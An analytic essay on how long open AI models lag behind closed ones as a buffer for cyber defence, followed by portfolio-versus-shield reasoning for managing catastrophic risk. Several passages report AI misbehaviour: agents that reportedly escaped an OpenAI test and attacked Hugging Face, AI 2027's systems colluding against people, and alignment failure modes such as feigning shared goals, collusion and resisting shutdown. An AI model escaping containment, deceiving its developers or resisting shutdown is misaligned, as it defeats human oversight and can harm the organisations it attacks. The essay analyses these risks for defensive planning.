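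Open models' lag behind closed ones depends partly on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI's scores are uncertain, so Epoch counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one is clearly better. Requiring the open model to have a higher estimated score raises the average lag in 2026 from four months to six. The true gap may be larger still, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, which developers cannot prepare for.

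AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as closed models from four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks on company networks, it matched a model almost seven months older. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months, so open models seemed to be catching up. But the simulated networks had no defenders, and AISI warned that its results could not predict how soon open models would match the large advances closed models had made in April 2026. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

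Raschka gives two figures for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, 64 days and 93 days. The model became available to download on 4 November 2026, 64 days after a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached the same score. The figure rose to 93 days by 3 December only because 29 more days had passed without a better open model. The lower figure is the better measure of the buffer, because anyone who started preparing for Fable 5.1's abilities on the day it came out had 64 days.

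The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out. A stronger Chinese open model was already available, so restricting American ones would do little to lengthen the buffer.

These estimates put the buffer at about two to seven months, and it is longer for cyberattacks than for AI in general. None of them covers AI help with biological weapons, and AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities.

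### What institutions can do in five months

The table compares a buffer of five months with the time that some tasks from earlier examples took.

| Task | Time it took | Time left exposed after a five-month buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations fully repair a software flaw that attackers are using (median) | 43 days | None |
| Companies develop the first COVID-19 vaccine and a strict regulator authorises it | 326 days | About 6 months |
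| American officials write a new policy on high-risk biology | More than 14 months | More than 9 months |
| Half the world receives a first dose of COVID-19 vaccine | About 23 months | About 18 months |

Even the first row makes defenders look better than they are, because organisations fully repaired only about a quarter of such flaws in 2025. Attackers can also adjust faster than defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes the argument that an online extortion gang can change tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot.

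Five months may be enough to install a fix that already exists, train staff or practise restoring systems from backups. It is far too short to invent and distribute a vaccine, or to agree on a law and hire people to enforce it. The buffer is therefore most useful to people who have already done the slow work. A city with germ-killing lamps already in its schools could switch them on in a day, but a city that still had to choose, buy and install them might need years.

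### Staged access to the strongest models

Developers can give defenders time to prepare by letting them use a powerful model before releasing it to everyone. Anthropic took this approach, called staged access, with Claude Mythos Preview in Project Glasswing. OpenAI has since offered a model called GPT-6 Cyber to a limited group of customers.

There is some evidence that access to an advanced AI model helps firms find and disclose more flaws. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reproduces a post about a study of 13 large American firms that received Mythos Preview in April 2026. Compared with 267 Chinese technology firms that could not get the model, the American firms disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected, or roughly 36 extra per firm each month. The gain was only about 40% in a comparison with 26 large firms outside China. The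 lower figure is probably more accurate because those firms are more like the 13, though some may have had similar tools of their own. The study counts disclosed flaws and does not measure how many users installed the fixes.

Firms outside the programme may also have gained a little, because freelance researchers who had been searching the 13 firms' software to earn rewards moved on to other companies' products.

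Even so, staged access leaves most defenders out. Anthropic chose the participants, and only one of the 13 firms was a bank. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that when AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open models, in the summer of 2026, its staff could not get access to a capable enough closed model. They defended themselves with open ones, including GLM-5.2.

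Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concludes that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated and says the industry should not release dangerous abilities openly. The incident supports the narrower claim that an open model can protect organisations that closed developers leave out, but it does not show whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall. Closed developers could reduce dependence on open models by giving emergency access to any organisation under attack.

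Restricting access also works only until somebody releases an equally good open model. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that open models were making the dispute over access to Mythos irrelevant. This is right if the restriction was meant to keep the ability scarce permanently, but if it was meant to gain a few months, it was still working in June, because the best open model was clearly weaker than Mythos.

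### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open model, in August 2026. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that the model produced a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts in one of Anthropic's tests, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On this measure, open models caught up with Mythos Preview in four or five months.

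Z.ai gave society slightly more time to adapt by temporarily withholding its model's weights. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay. Such delays are voluntary. The Next Web says the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models reportedly did not cover open ones.

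In early October Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, pointed out that more than a month had passed since the weights came out and little seemed to have changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview had been open from the start. Then so many serious software flaws came to light that people began calling the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it. He notes that emergency security teams were under strain, but that finding a flaw is only one step in a successful attack.

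It is hard to tell from these months who was right. The lack of a disaster could mean that the warnings were exaggerated, or that defenders had used their head start well. Attackers also need time to learn to use a new tool, so two quiet months would not prove much. Defenders found and repaired many of the flaws disclosed in October, so a rise in disclosures is partly a sign of adaptation.

Defenders may have much less time to deal with a single software flaw than with AI's general ability to find flaws. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment with Firefox, whose developers publish fixes to its code before users receive them in an update. The AI model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. In these cases, an attack was possible before users could install the fix. Delivering updates faster would help, but knowing in advance what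 AI can do would not be enough.

By November open models were also very cheap to use. Mediafax reports tests by Vals, a company that evaluates AI, in which a restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% of its objectives in simulated break-ins and an open DeepSeek model achieved 73%. In the harder of two scenarios, the OpenAI model scored 27 out of 31 and the DeepSeek model scored 21. Each attempt cost $2 or $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model. Vals's chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, sees the low price as an advantage for companies that want to test their own networks. It might let small companies run tests they could never have hired a professional to do, but it might also let a criminal attack hundreds of small companies.

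### Do forecasts leave out the defenders?

Forecasters disagree about whether defenders could keep up if AI improved much faster. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and quickly becoming far more capable than people. In its darker ending, they kill almost everyone with engineered germs in 2030. Vitalik Buterin, who developed d/acc, objects that the scenario has the dangerous AI advance greatly while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are now. He argues that if AI could fill the countryside with robot-built factories by 2030, other AI systems could surely have put air filters, germ-killing lamps and virus detectors in most buildings by then.

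This is a good objection to any forecast that speeds up only one side. It is weaker against *AI 2027*, where the leading American and Chinese systems secretly work together against people, who would then have no equally capable system to build their defences. Toner makes a similar exception. She expects adaptation to help against people who misuse AI, because societies have long experience of criminals with new tools, but she is much less confident that it would help against AI that escapes human control. Bernardi and his co-authors do apply their approach to loss of control, with measures such as limiting automated decisions in important fields. These measures work best if people adopt them before coming to depend on the systems.

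Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give a different reason for doubt, which is that some fields favour attackers even when both sides have AI. Biology is the clearest example. One person could release a contagious germ, while defenders might have to protect billions of people. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds the objection that defence has to succeed in every dangerous field at once.

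To illustrate MIRI's point, suppose defenders have a 90% chance of being ready in each of five such fields. Good work in four fields would not make up for failure in the fifth, so they need to be ready in all five. If the chances are independent, the probability of that is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

However, restricting AI faces much the same difficulty, because a restriction has to hold for every capable developer in every country. In a hypothetical case with ten developers, each independently having a 95% chance of complying, the chance that all ten comply is about 60%. The need to succeed everywhere is therefore not by itself a reason to prefer restriction. MIRI's argument is stronger if only a few developers need to comply, as may be true of the most advanced models, and weaker once many can build a dangerous system. Toner similarly thinks export controls on chips could limit who builds the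 most advanced systems but would be useless against somebody with eight chips in a basement.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats it as uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI in cybersecurity. This uncertainty makes it unwise to rely on defenders gaining more, but it is also a reason to doubt that defence must fail.

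### Using AI to speed up protection

If AI speeds up attacks, defenders can use it too. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends bringing forward the uses of AI that help people deal with its dangers. AI might help find software flaws, design vaccines, detect outbreaks or check whether countries are keeping an agreement. The paper also warns against leaving every problem to future AI, because some dangers may arrive before the systems that could help with them.

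As long as the best closed models are a few months ahead of what attackers can download, defenders can use these newer models to protect against attacks that use the older ones. Toner thinks this can work to some extent, but only as part of a wider effort that includes measures that don't use AI.

Even if attackers and defenders have the same AI, defenders can fall further behind because AI speeds up some steps more than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack takes ten months of research and two months to carry out, while protection against it takes six months of research and 18 months of testing, manufacture and installation. Protection then takes 24 months, 12 months longer than the attack. If AI makes research ten times faster for both sides, the attack takes three months (1 + 2) and protection takes 18.6 (0.6 + 18), so the difference grows to 15.6 months.

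The example reverses if the attacker faces the slow steps, as someone might who needs rare materials and a secret factory. Defenders can also take some of their slow steps in advance. Those steps may take hardly any time if the protection is almost entirely software, as in a web service that one company controls. AI is therefore likely to help such companies sooner than it helps a country that still has to vaccinate its population.

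A sudden discovery could also shorten the time available. Toner warns that a new technique may make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Defenders would then have no buffer for the new ability, because attackers would already have the models.

### When safety research makes AI more capable

Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more powerful, and so make its dangers arrive sooner. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of whom worked on safety, showed that people could train an AI system by repeatedly choosing the better of two attempts. Developers now use versions of this method to make models follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The method also made chatbots far more useful, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, whose success drew much more money and competition into AI.

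Work on defences can also add risk less directly. A company that finds a way to make its model more reliable may give it more responsibility or sell it to more customers. Developers can train a model to score higher on a test for a dangerous ability. Published results can also guide criminals. AISI's comparison, for example, names the strongest open model for cyberattacks at the time and estimates what each attempt costs. Publishing this information probably helps defenders more, because they need to know how much time they have, while determined attackers can try the models for themselves.

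These effects are a reason to choose projects carefully. Protecting a model's weights from theft does little to make the model more capable, but a better training method may make it much more capable. What would have happened otherwise also matters. If commercial developers were about to discover the same training method, safety researchers who publish it first bring the danger forward only slightly.

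Tests for dangerous abilities can cause harm. In 2026, some led to breaches of real organisations. One was the attack on Hugging Face, which Cybernews reports was carried out by agents that had escaped from a test at OpenAI. Developers still need to run such tests, because otherwise defenders might not learn that a model has a dangerous ability until somebody uses it against them. But the tests need much stronger containment.

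## When several measures do better than one shield

Few defenders can afford everything that might help, so most have to choose between perfecting one shield, spreading the same money over several measures, and pressing for restraint. The choice depends heavily on how much they know about the danger beforehand and whether they would survive being wrong about it.

### Wildavsky's five conditions

In his 1988 book, the American political scientist Wildavsky argued for relying mainly on resilience. Precaution, which he called anticipation, depends on a central authority predicting and preventing a danger before it does any damage. He thought this was the better strategy only if the authority knows what will happen, when, how to stop it and how much to do, and then acts on that knowledge.

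All five conditions have to hold at once. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding (an invented figure), all five would hold only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%). In the 1976 swine flu campaign, for example, American officials had a vaccine but wrongly predicted what the virus would do. Wildavsky thought that people who predict badly can still rely on resilience, which they develop by coping with trouble. A society that prevented every small failure would have little practice at coping when a large one came.

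One of his examples of resilience is a drug industry that can create medicines for new diseases. People have to build such an industry before a disease appears, so resilience also needs preparation. But they can prepare without knowing which disease is coming.

The five conditions are stricter than they need to be, because a large enough harm can justify acting on weak knowledge. A precaution with only a 5% chance of preventing a harm is still worth taking if the harm would be more than 20 times as large as the precaution's cost. Nobody knows when a quantum computer will break today's encryption, but replacing it early costs little compared with having secrets exposed, so not knowing the date is a poor reason to wait. Wildavsky himself agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

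### When the first error is final

Resilience depends on people surviving their mistakes, but Bostrom's *Existential Risks* considers mistakes they would not survive. He defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit its potential. For such risks, he calls the approach of seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from experience "unworkable". People would have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it. He also warns that their fears and institutions may be poor guides, because both developed through disasters that humanity survived.

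The disagreement is partly about how likely each mistake is to be final. Suppose people have to make 20 mistakes with a new technology before they can handle it safely. If each mistake has a 0.1% chance of being final, they have a 98% chance of getting through all 20. If each has a 10% chance, that falls to 12%. (These figures are also invented.) Learning from mistakes is sensible in the first case and reckless in the second, but for a technology that nobody has built, people can only guess which case they are in.

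Bostrom's own list of ways humanity could end includes "something unforeseen", because he thinks it would be foolish to be confident that people have already imagined every significant risk. Nobody can design a shield against a danger nobody has thought of, but stored food and scattered settlements might help people survive many different disasters, including some unforeseen ones. So Bostrom's objection is convincing for final dangers that people can describe in advance, but general resilience is still the main protection against the rest.

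### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's later paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. They have not yet drawn a black one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

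Bostrom's main example begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long. He would have had to tell other physicists why they should stop publishing, and that would have spread the idea. A government might have closed physics departments and, after the first explosions, confiscated glass and batteries. But scattered pieces of glass would have remained for a long time, and a few people would have used them to make bombs.

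The hypothesis itself is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
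- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when national security is at stake.
- People have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

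A vulnerability opens when somebody discovers the dangerous method and closes when people can afford to stop it from doing unacceptable damage. The period in between is close to the exposure gap. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom predicted such a period for nanotechnology, because a destructive replicator seemed much easier to develop than an active shield. If no protection is possible, the vulnerability stays open unless people lose the ability to make the weapon.

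Learning from error can fail even when most people survive. Devastation in this sense need not be final. If 15% of humanity died, the other 85% could in principle learn from the disaster. But in Bostrom's example the lesson would hardly help them, because they would still know how to make the bombs and would still have no defence.

Bostrom argues that protecting against black balls generally would require far stronger global governance and real-time surveillance of everyone, everywhere. Such a system would be a single shield against all of them, and it could add a risk as large as the danger it guards against. Whoever controlled it could oppress the whole world, and nobody outside would be left to resist. Bostrom leaves open whether the system would be desirable.

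He also describes narrower measures that would give partial protection. Governments could require background checks for staff in some biological laboratories. They could also have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. These measures would not help against a bomb made of glass, but they would be much less dangerous in the wrong hands than universal surveillance.

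### Three layers against extinction

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), offer a way to divide effort between precaution and resilience. A danger has to get past three layers of protection before it can cause extinction. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets enough people survive a global catastrophe to recover. (They use "resilience" only for this last layer, so it is narrower than Wildavsky's idea.)

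Let *c* be the chance that the danger causes a catastrophe within some period, such as this century. Let *g* be the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* the chance that a global catastrophe then causes extinction. The chance of extinction is

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*.

With invented values of 20% for *c*, 50% for *g* and 10% for *e*, *p* is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1%. Halving any one of the three chances halves *p*, because *p* is their product. Planners should therefore ask which chance they can halve the most times with the money they have.

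Comparing reductions in percentage points would be misleading. Taking five points off *c* reduces *p* from 1% to 0.75%, and taking five points off *g* reduces it only to 0.9%. Taking five points off *e* reduces *p* to 0.5%, because *e* starts at only 10%.

Spreading money across layers can do better because each layer has diminishing returns. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that halving *c* costs $1 billion the first time, $2 billion the second, $4 billion the third and $8 billion the fourth, while the first halving of either *g* or *e* costs $3 billion. A government with $3 billion should spend it all on prevention, which halves *c* twice and cuts *p* to a quarter. With $9 billion, it could halve *c* only three times on prevention alone, cutting *p* to an eighth. If it spent $3 billion on each layer, it would get four halvings and cut *p* to a sixteenth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues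 conclude that defending all three layers tends to be best only for people who can spend a lot in total.

Even a large budget should leave out a layer that nobody can improve. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the catastrophe is global almost at once, so *g* is close to 100% and very hard to halve. Money does more good when spent on finding and deflecting asteroids, or on securing food for survivors. The case against relying on countermeasures to mirror bacteria is similar, because nobody knows how to protect whole ecosystems once the bacteria are spreading.

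Epidemics give people many chances to respond, though people can miss the early ones if the disease has a long incubation period. Nuclear war offers few chances because a handful of people can launch a whole arsenal, but stopping the launch would prevent most of the damage.

The model leaves out how strengthening one layer might affect another, an important limit that its creators acknowledge. Travel restrictions during a pandemic, for example, could slow the spread of the disease but also delay research on a treatment.

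A measure can even halve *c* without making anyone safer. Suppose half of the possible catastrophes are accidents that emergency teams would always contain, and half are deliberate attacks that they would never contain. A measure that prevents all the accidents cuts *c* from 20% to 10%. But every remaining catastrophe is an attack, so *g* rises from 50% to 100% and *p* stays the same. Planners therefore need to check whether a measure stops the catastrophes that would get past the other layers.

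### When every measure fails together

The main argument for a portfolio is that several mediocre measures can outperform one good shield. For example, a shield might fail 5% of the time, while four weaker measures each fail 30% of the time. If any one of the four is enough to stop the danger and they fail independently, all four fail together only 0.3⁴ = 0.81% of the time, about a sixth as often as the shield.

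Now suppose there is a 10% chance of an event that would defeat all four measures. The portfolio then fails 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.0081 = 10.7% of the time, about twice as often as the shield. The two options are equally reliable when the event has a probability of about 4.2%, because 0.042 + 0.958 × 0.0081 is roughly 5%.

| Chance of a common cause | Four measures all fail | Eight measures all fail | The single shield fails |
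|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.81% | 0.007% | 5% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 1.0% | 5% |
| 4.2% | 5.0% | 4.2% | 5% |
| 10% | 10.7% | 10.0% | 5% |

When the common cause of failure has a 10% chance of occurring, doubling the number of measures from four to eight barely changes the overall failure rate. Keeping four measures but halving the chance of the common cause cuts that rate from 10.7% to 5.8%. Once a portfolio has several measures, removing a cause of failure they share usually helps more than adding another measure.

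People can often find a common cause of failure by asking what all the measures depend on. One convincing decoy could fool all four missile interceptors fired at a warhead, ten vaccine candidates could share an approach that doesn't work, and one software bug could expose both halves of a hybrid encryption scheme. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against storing plans for a power cut on computers.

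Sometimes the common cause lies outside the system. In 1977 two airliners collided on a runway in Tenerife, in the deadliest accident in aviation history. Planes normally used separate routes for taxiing and taking off, but a terrorist attack at another airport had diverted so many planes to Tenerife that this arrangement broke down. A war or a breakdown in international cooperation could likewise weaken prevention, response and resilience together, even if it were unrelated to the danger they were meant to stop.

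### How more guards can mean less security

The calculation above assumes that adding a measure doesn't weaken the others. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials quickly added guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could increase the risk they were hired to reduce. A larger force is more likely to include someone secretly working for the attackers. Guards may also try less hard because they expect their colleagues to act, which Sagan calls "social shirking". And extra guards can create false confidence, which he calls "overcompensation".

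Harvard's Matthew Bunn replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) that the result depends on how strong these effects are, which no public data show. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a single guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead tried lowering each guard's effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current value for every guard added. The table gives the chance that at least one guard stops the attack under each assumption.

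| Guards | Each extra guard subtracts 15 points | Each extra guard cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each extra guard cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, six guards are useless. Bunn finds this implausible because many sites around the world employ large numbers of guards, and their managers evidently think the guards do some good. He also argues that larger forces can be better in ways Sagan leaves out. Guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. With more colleagues, they might stay and fight.

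Bunn makes a similar point about traitors. If each guard has a 1% chance of being a traitor (an invented figure), a force of five has about a 5% chance of including at least one, and a force of 20 has an 18% chance. But a single traitor could decide a fight between five guards and three attackers, and probably could not if there were 20 guards. A larger force can also require two people to be present for any critical task.

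Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three ideas. A common failure could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking wasted effort and made the common failure worse. The simulation shows that Sagan's reasoning is coherent, but not how strong the effects are at a real plant. Bunn suggested measuring them in the mock break-ins that nuclear plants already stage, although guards may behave better when they know they are being tested.

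Sagan's warning matters most where the same people operate several measures or know that others are in place. A scientist who knows that colleagues will check a sample may check it less carefully, but an air filter works equally well with or without a germ-killing lamp in the room.

### Many defences against attackers that learn

Against human attackers, the number of attempts matters as well as the number of defences. A computer worm today repeats the same method, so against a given target its attempts usually all fail or all succeed. AI could make each attempt different. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates how many defences would then be enough. If each of *n* defences fails with probability *f*, and attackers make *N* independent attempts, the chance that at least one attempt gets past every defence is

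*L* = 1 − (1 − *f*ⁿ)ᴺ.

Suppose each of ten defences fails 43% of the time. One attempt has about a 0.02% chance of getting past all ten, so five attempts have about a 0.1% chance of at least one success. By the same calculation, about 27 equally weak defences would keep that chance at 0.1% against five million attempts. Each tenfold increase in attempts requires fewer than three extra defences. This is encouraging for defenders, who may fear that cheap AI attacks will overwhelm them.

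A defence can also help by slowing attackers down until somebody notices them. If AI speeds up attack and detection equally, each attack is as likely to succeed as before, but attackers can make more attempts in the same time. A few more defences can again make up for this. If AI speeds up attackers more than it speeds up detection, the risk of a successful attack grows much faster.

In Lohn's hardest case, attackers learn, so a defence that one attacker has broken stays broken for that attacker until defenders discover the attack and repair the damage. Lohn considers 100,000 attackers facing 15 defences, each of which takes about 20 attempts to break. Defenders detect 5% of attempts. The chance that any attacker gets through all 15 defences undetected is a little under 5%, and doubling the number of defences would make that chance negligible.

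If defenders detected 2.5% of attempts instead of 5%, Lohn's formula implies that somebody would almost certainly get through. Defenders rarely know their detection rate precisely, because they can't count the attacks they miss, so they need a large safety margin.

Lohn describes the models as simplifications, and they assume that defences fail independently. A common cause of failure would greatly weaken the result. Suppose each attempt also has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a way around every defence at once, such as an administrator's password. A million attempts would then have about a 63% chance of at least one success, even with a thousand defences. When attackers can easily make many varied attempts, it is more urgent to look for flaws that all the defences share.

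### Shared failures among AI safety methods

AI developers increasingly combine several safety methods because none is reliable enough alone. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether these methods would fail under the same conditions.

Dung and Mai compare seven methods of making AI systems behave as intended with seven conditions that could make them fail. The table covers five of the methods and six of the conditions. In the most common method, developers train a model on human ratings, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Other developers have an AI system give the ratings, or use a weaker system to train a stronger one. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers identify activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, and then change that activity.

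| Condition | Human ratings | AI ratings, or a weaker system as trainer | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI abilities become extreme or grow in sudden jumps | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| The model learns early to pretend that it shares its developers' goals | May fail | May fail | Holds | May fail |
| AI systems collude with each other | Holds | May fail | May fail | Holds |
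| Training on one narrow task causes bad behaviour in many others | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| The model applies its safety training in dangerous ways in new situations | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail |

The three cheapest methods, in the first two columns, share almost all their weaknesses, so a developer who used all three would have much less protection than three independent methods would give. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since only the last condition could defeat both. But Dung and Mai know of no leading general-purpose model trained with debate, so nobody can yet say how well the combination would work.

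They also conclude that researchers should often prefer a method with different weaknesses to one that fails less often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's present method fails 10% of the time. A similar new method fails only 5% of the time, but always in cases where the present one also fails, so both fail together 5% of the time. A very different method fails 30% of the time, but independently of the present one, so both fail together only 3% of the time. The very different method is therefore the better addition, even though it fails more often on its own.

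Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and the entries in their table are their judgements rather than test results. In one case, they mark a method called iterated amplification as free of the danger that models will deceive people or collude, but contradict this in the text, where they write that the method may be prone to both. Developers can use the comparison to decide which combinations to test, but not to calculate how safe a system is.

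The paper also recommends keeping some methods in reserve. For example, if AI systems began to resist being switched off, developers could change to a training method that made this less likely. This helps only if developers notice the problem in time and are willing to change methods.

### Testing plans that people can adjust

Researchers have tested adjustable plans mainly in computer models of environmental problems. In *When We Don't Know the Costs or the Benefits* (1996), Robert Lempert, Michael Schlesinger and Steven Bankes compared three climate policies. Two relied on fixed forecasts, with one doing little to cut emissions and the other stabilising them. Under the third, people corrected course as they observed the climate and the economy. The researchers tested the policies in linked climate and economic models under a wide range of assumptions, including sudden climate change and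 breakthroughs that made it much cheaper to cut emissions. Each fixed policy did well when its forecast was right but could fail badly when it was wrong, while the adaptive policy avoided the large errors.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a danger will turn out to be either mild or severe. The figures give each plan's total cost, including any harm it fails to prevent.

| Plan | Cost if mild | Cost if severe | Largest excess over the best plan |
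|---|---|---|---|
| Do little | 1 | 20 | 12 |
| Do a lot | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Start small, then adjust | 2 | 10 | 2 |

In every case, the best plan does only slightly better than the adjustable one. Someone who knew the danger was severe should do a lot from the beginning. Wildavsky likewise favoured precaution when people know enough to get it right.

The advantage disappears if the severe harm arrives before anyone can tell that the danger is severe. Lempert and Myles Collins studied such a problem in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (2007). In their model, people benefit from adding pollution to a lake, but above some unknown level the lake may change irreversibly. They compared the plan with the best expected result, a precautionary approach, and three ways of looking for a robust plan, one that works acceptably under many assumptions. The three ways, which included keeping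 options open, led to similar plans. They found that a robust plan may be preferable to the one with the best expected result if people are deeply uncertain and have a rich enough set of options.

An adaptive approach can therefore sometimes work even when one mistake would be irreversible, provided that people stay far enough below the threshold while they learn. They also need a warning early enough to react before they reach the threshold. In these models, people correct course promptly. Governments are often slower, so a plan that depends on quick corrections needs to give someone the authority in advance to make them.

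### Choosing between a portfolio, a shield and restraint

Comparing only failure rates leaves out the risk each option adds, which can reverse the result. In this example, where all the numbers are illustrative, a danger carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. The shield from the earlier example lets 5% of the danger through but adds 0.3 percentage points of risk. The four measures let 10.7% through but add only 0.1 points. Restraint lets 20% through and adds no risk, although people lose whatever benefits the technology would have brought.

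| Choice | Danger that gets through | Added risk | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single shield | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.35% |
| Four measures with a common cause | 0.11% | 0.1% | 0.21% |
| Restraint | 0.2% | None | 0.2% |

The portfolio fails about twice as often as the shield but is still safer. Restraint is the least reliable of the three at stopping the danger, but it has the lowest total risk because it adds none of its own. Small changes in these numbers would change this ranking.

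A portfolio is the best choice when people don't know exactly what form the danger will take, can survive some failures, and have measures that fail for different reasons. Each measure should add little risk, because the added risks accumulate, and defenders need enough money to do several things properly. With many good measures, a portfolio is more reliable than a shield if a single cause is less likely to defeat all of them than the shield is to fail. Adjusting the mix over time helps if warnings come early enough to act on.

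A single shield makes sense if people understand the danger well, can test the shield without creating what it protects against, and can repair or replace it when it fails. It is also better than several measures that all depend on the same thing, since those would cost more and still fail together. People with little money may do best to spend it all on the layer whose chance of failure they can halve most cheaply.

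The case for restraint is strong when the first failure could be final and neither response nor resilience can be improved much. It is even stronger if defenders would have to make the dangerous thing to test their protection. But restraint also has to be workable. Few groups should be able to break it, others should be able to notice if one does, and safer technologies should offer most of the same benefits. If many groups can already build the technology in secret, restraint may only delay the danger. The delay is still valuable if people use it for measures that add little risk, such as air filters or stored food, which would still help if restraint failed.
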